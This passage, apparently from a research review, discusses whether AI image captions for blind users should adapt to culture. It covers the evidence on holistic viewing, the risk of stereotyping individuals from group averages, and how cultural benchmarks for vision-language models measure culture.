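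Adapting captions can also be useful for reasons that don't depend on a theory of attention. Karamolegkou and colleagues had annotators find culturally specific photographs and suggest better captions for them. Raters preferred these captions to those of all six models tested, including GPT-4o. The raters had to imagine describing the image to a visually impaired friend, so their ranking may reflect sighted people's guesses about what that friend would want. Still, a person who knows what sambar is would probably rather hear "sambar" than "soup".

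The case is much weaker for adapting the balance between central figures and background in a description. The human evidence that Japanese people see holistically is too inconsistent to justify describing the background first for Japanese users, and much of the tendency of Japanese captions to open with the background follows from grammar. A Japanese description should follow Japanese word order, but that doesn't require saying more about the background.

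### The risk of stereotyping

Even a real difference between groups is a poor basis for guessing about one person. Take the clearest gaze result for ordinary photographs, in which Taiwanese students looked at the background for longer than Czech students, by 0.90 standard deviations. Suppose an app classifies every Taiwanese student as a "long" background viewer and every Czech student as a "short" one, with the dividing line halfway between the group averages. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, the app will be wrong about

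$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{0.90}{2}\right)\approx 33\%$$

of the students. This is the error for the trait that the researchers measured. The app would have to make a further guess about what a person who looks at the background for longer wants to hear described.

That further guess would be unreliable. In *Cultural differences are not always reducible to individual differences*, Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2010) gave people ten measures of analytic and holistic thinking. The measures distinguished groups, but individuals' scores showed no coherent pattern across the measures. The researchers concluded that a measure can be valid for comparing groups without being valid for comparing individuals.

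Thinking styles also vary within countries. *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* notes that holistic thought is more common in China's rice-farming areas than in its wheat-farming areas. The usual explanation is that rice farming requires more cooperation, but *Negative Affect during a Collective (but Not an Individual) Task* cautions that a regional link between cooperation and attention needn't hold for individuals. Assuming that it does is called the ecological fallacy.

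Language is no better as a substitute. *Is It Culture or Is It Language?* (Ji, Zhang and Nisbett, 2004) found that bilingual Chinese people grouped objects by their relationships more than European Americans did, whether tested in Chinese or English. Those from mainland China and Taiwan gave more relational answers in Chinese than in English. An app that inferred culture from an English-language setting would therefore misclassify many bilinguals, but ignoring language altogether would miss its effect on how some of them group objects. Location would have been misleading too, since the T-shirt's owner lived in the United States.

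Models add stereotypes when asked to imitate a nationality. *From Anger to Joy* (2025) tested four language models with 110 nationalities and found that the models overgeneralised cultural norms when attributing emotions. National labels can also hide variety within a country. In *AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023), a study of image generators with 36 participants in Pakistan, India and Bangladesh, the prompt "Indian food" produced only dishes that participants associated with North India.

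Descriptions can turn individual things into stereotypes even without such a label. In *Polytropos*, an image generator made pictures from models' descriptions of 374 museum objects. Another model recognised the recorded culture in 52% of the original photographs and in 55% to 59% of the generated pictures, depending on which model had written the descriptions. The increase is clear for only two of the five models. Only 0.49% of the generated pictures were recognisable as the particular object, compared with 2.67% of the photographs. Curators' texts pointed to a particular object in 33% of cases, and the models' descriptions in 8% to 13%. Asking such models for more culturally typical descriptions could make this stereotyping worse.

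Adaptation doesn't require guessing a person's way of seeing, and this is the best reply to the stereotyping objection. An app can recognise an Apsara on a shirt from the picture, whoever owns the shirt. It can also use the user's stated preferences or earlier questions. Developers can also train one model on native captions in many languages and give it to everyone. In the fine-tuning experiments in *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages*, a model trained on an equal mixture of seven languages was second only to the model trained on the language being tested, for five of the seven. This approach loses some accuracy in each language, but nobody has to classify the user.

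### What cultural tests measure

Current tests can't easily establish whether any of this works. In *Cultural Evaluations of Vision-Language Models Have a Lot to Learn*, Yadav, Tilton and colleagues (2025) examined 35 papers on culture and vision-language models and argue that many tests reduce culture to naming things. A typical CVQA question asks for the name of a Philippine rice cake. Yadav and colleagues would also ask who usually prepares it, whether people make it at home or buy it at a street stall, and whether it has religious significance. These questions are closer to what a person might want explained, although a photograph alone often doesn't contain the answers.

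They also object that tests treat culture as fixed and often let outsiders judge it. They would prefer members of a culture to decide what a test should cover and whether an answer is good. They also propose considering holistic and analytic viewing when collecting annotations. This would be risky if it meant deciding in advance which annotators are holistic, because the measures of that style agree so little with each other. Recording who wrote each caption, in which language and under which instructions would let researchers look for differences without assuming them.

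Automatic scores can penalise information that users value. When Karamolegkou and colleagues prompted six models for cultural information, a score based on word overlap with the culturally revised captions fell for five of them. Yet people preferred the culturally prompted captions for four of the six models, including at least three whose scores fell. Some of those captions also contained filler, such as the remark that a label was "hinting at the drink's cultural origin", which doesn't tell a blind user which drink it is.

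*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) takes the approach that Yadav and colleagues recommend. To let blind people judge generated pictures of guide canes, a blind member of the research team wrote a template for describing the pictures, which always included the cane's shape, material and colour. Researchers could approach cultural differences in description the same way, by asking blind people in several countries what they want to know about a set of scenes and then scoring how well a model provides it. If people in Japan asked about the background more often, that would be a better reason to describe more of it than any eye-tracking average.
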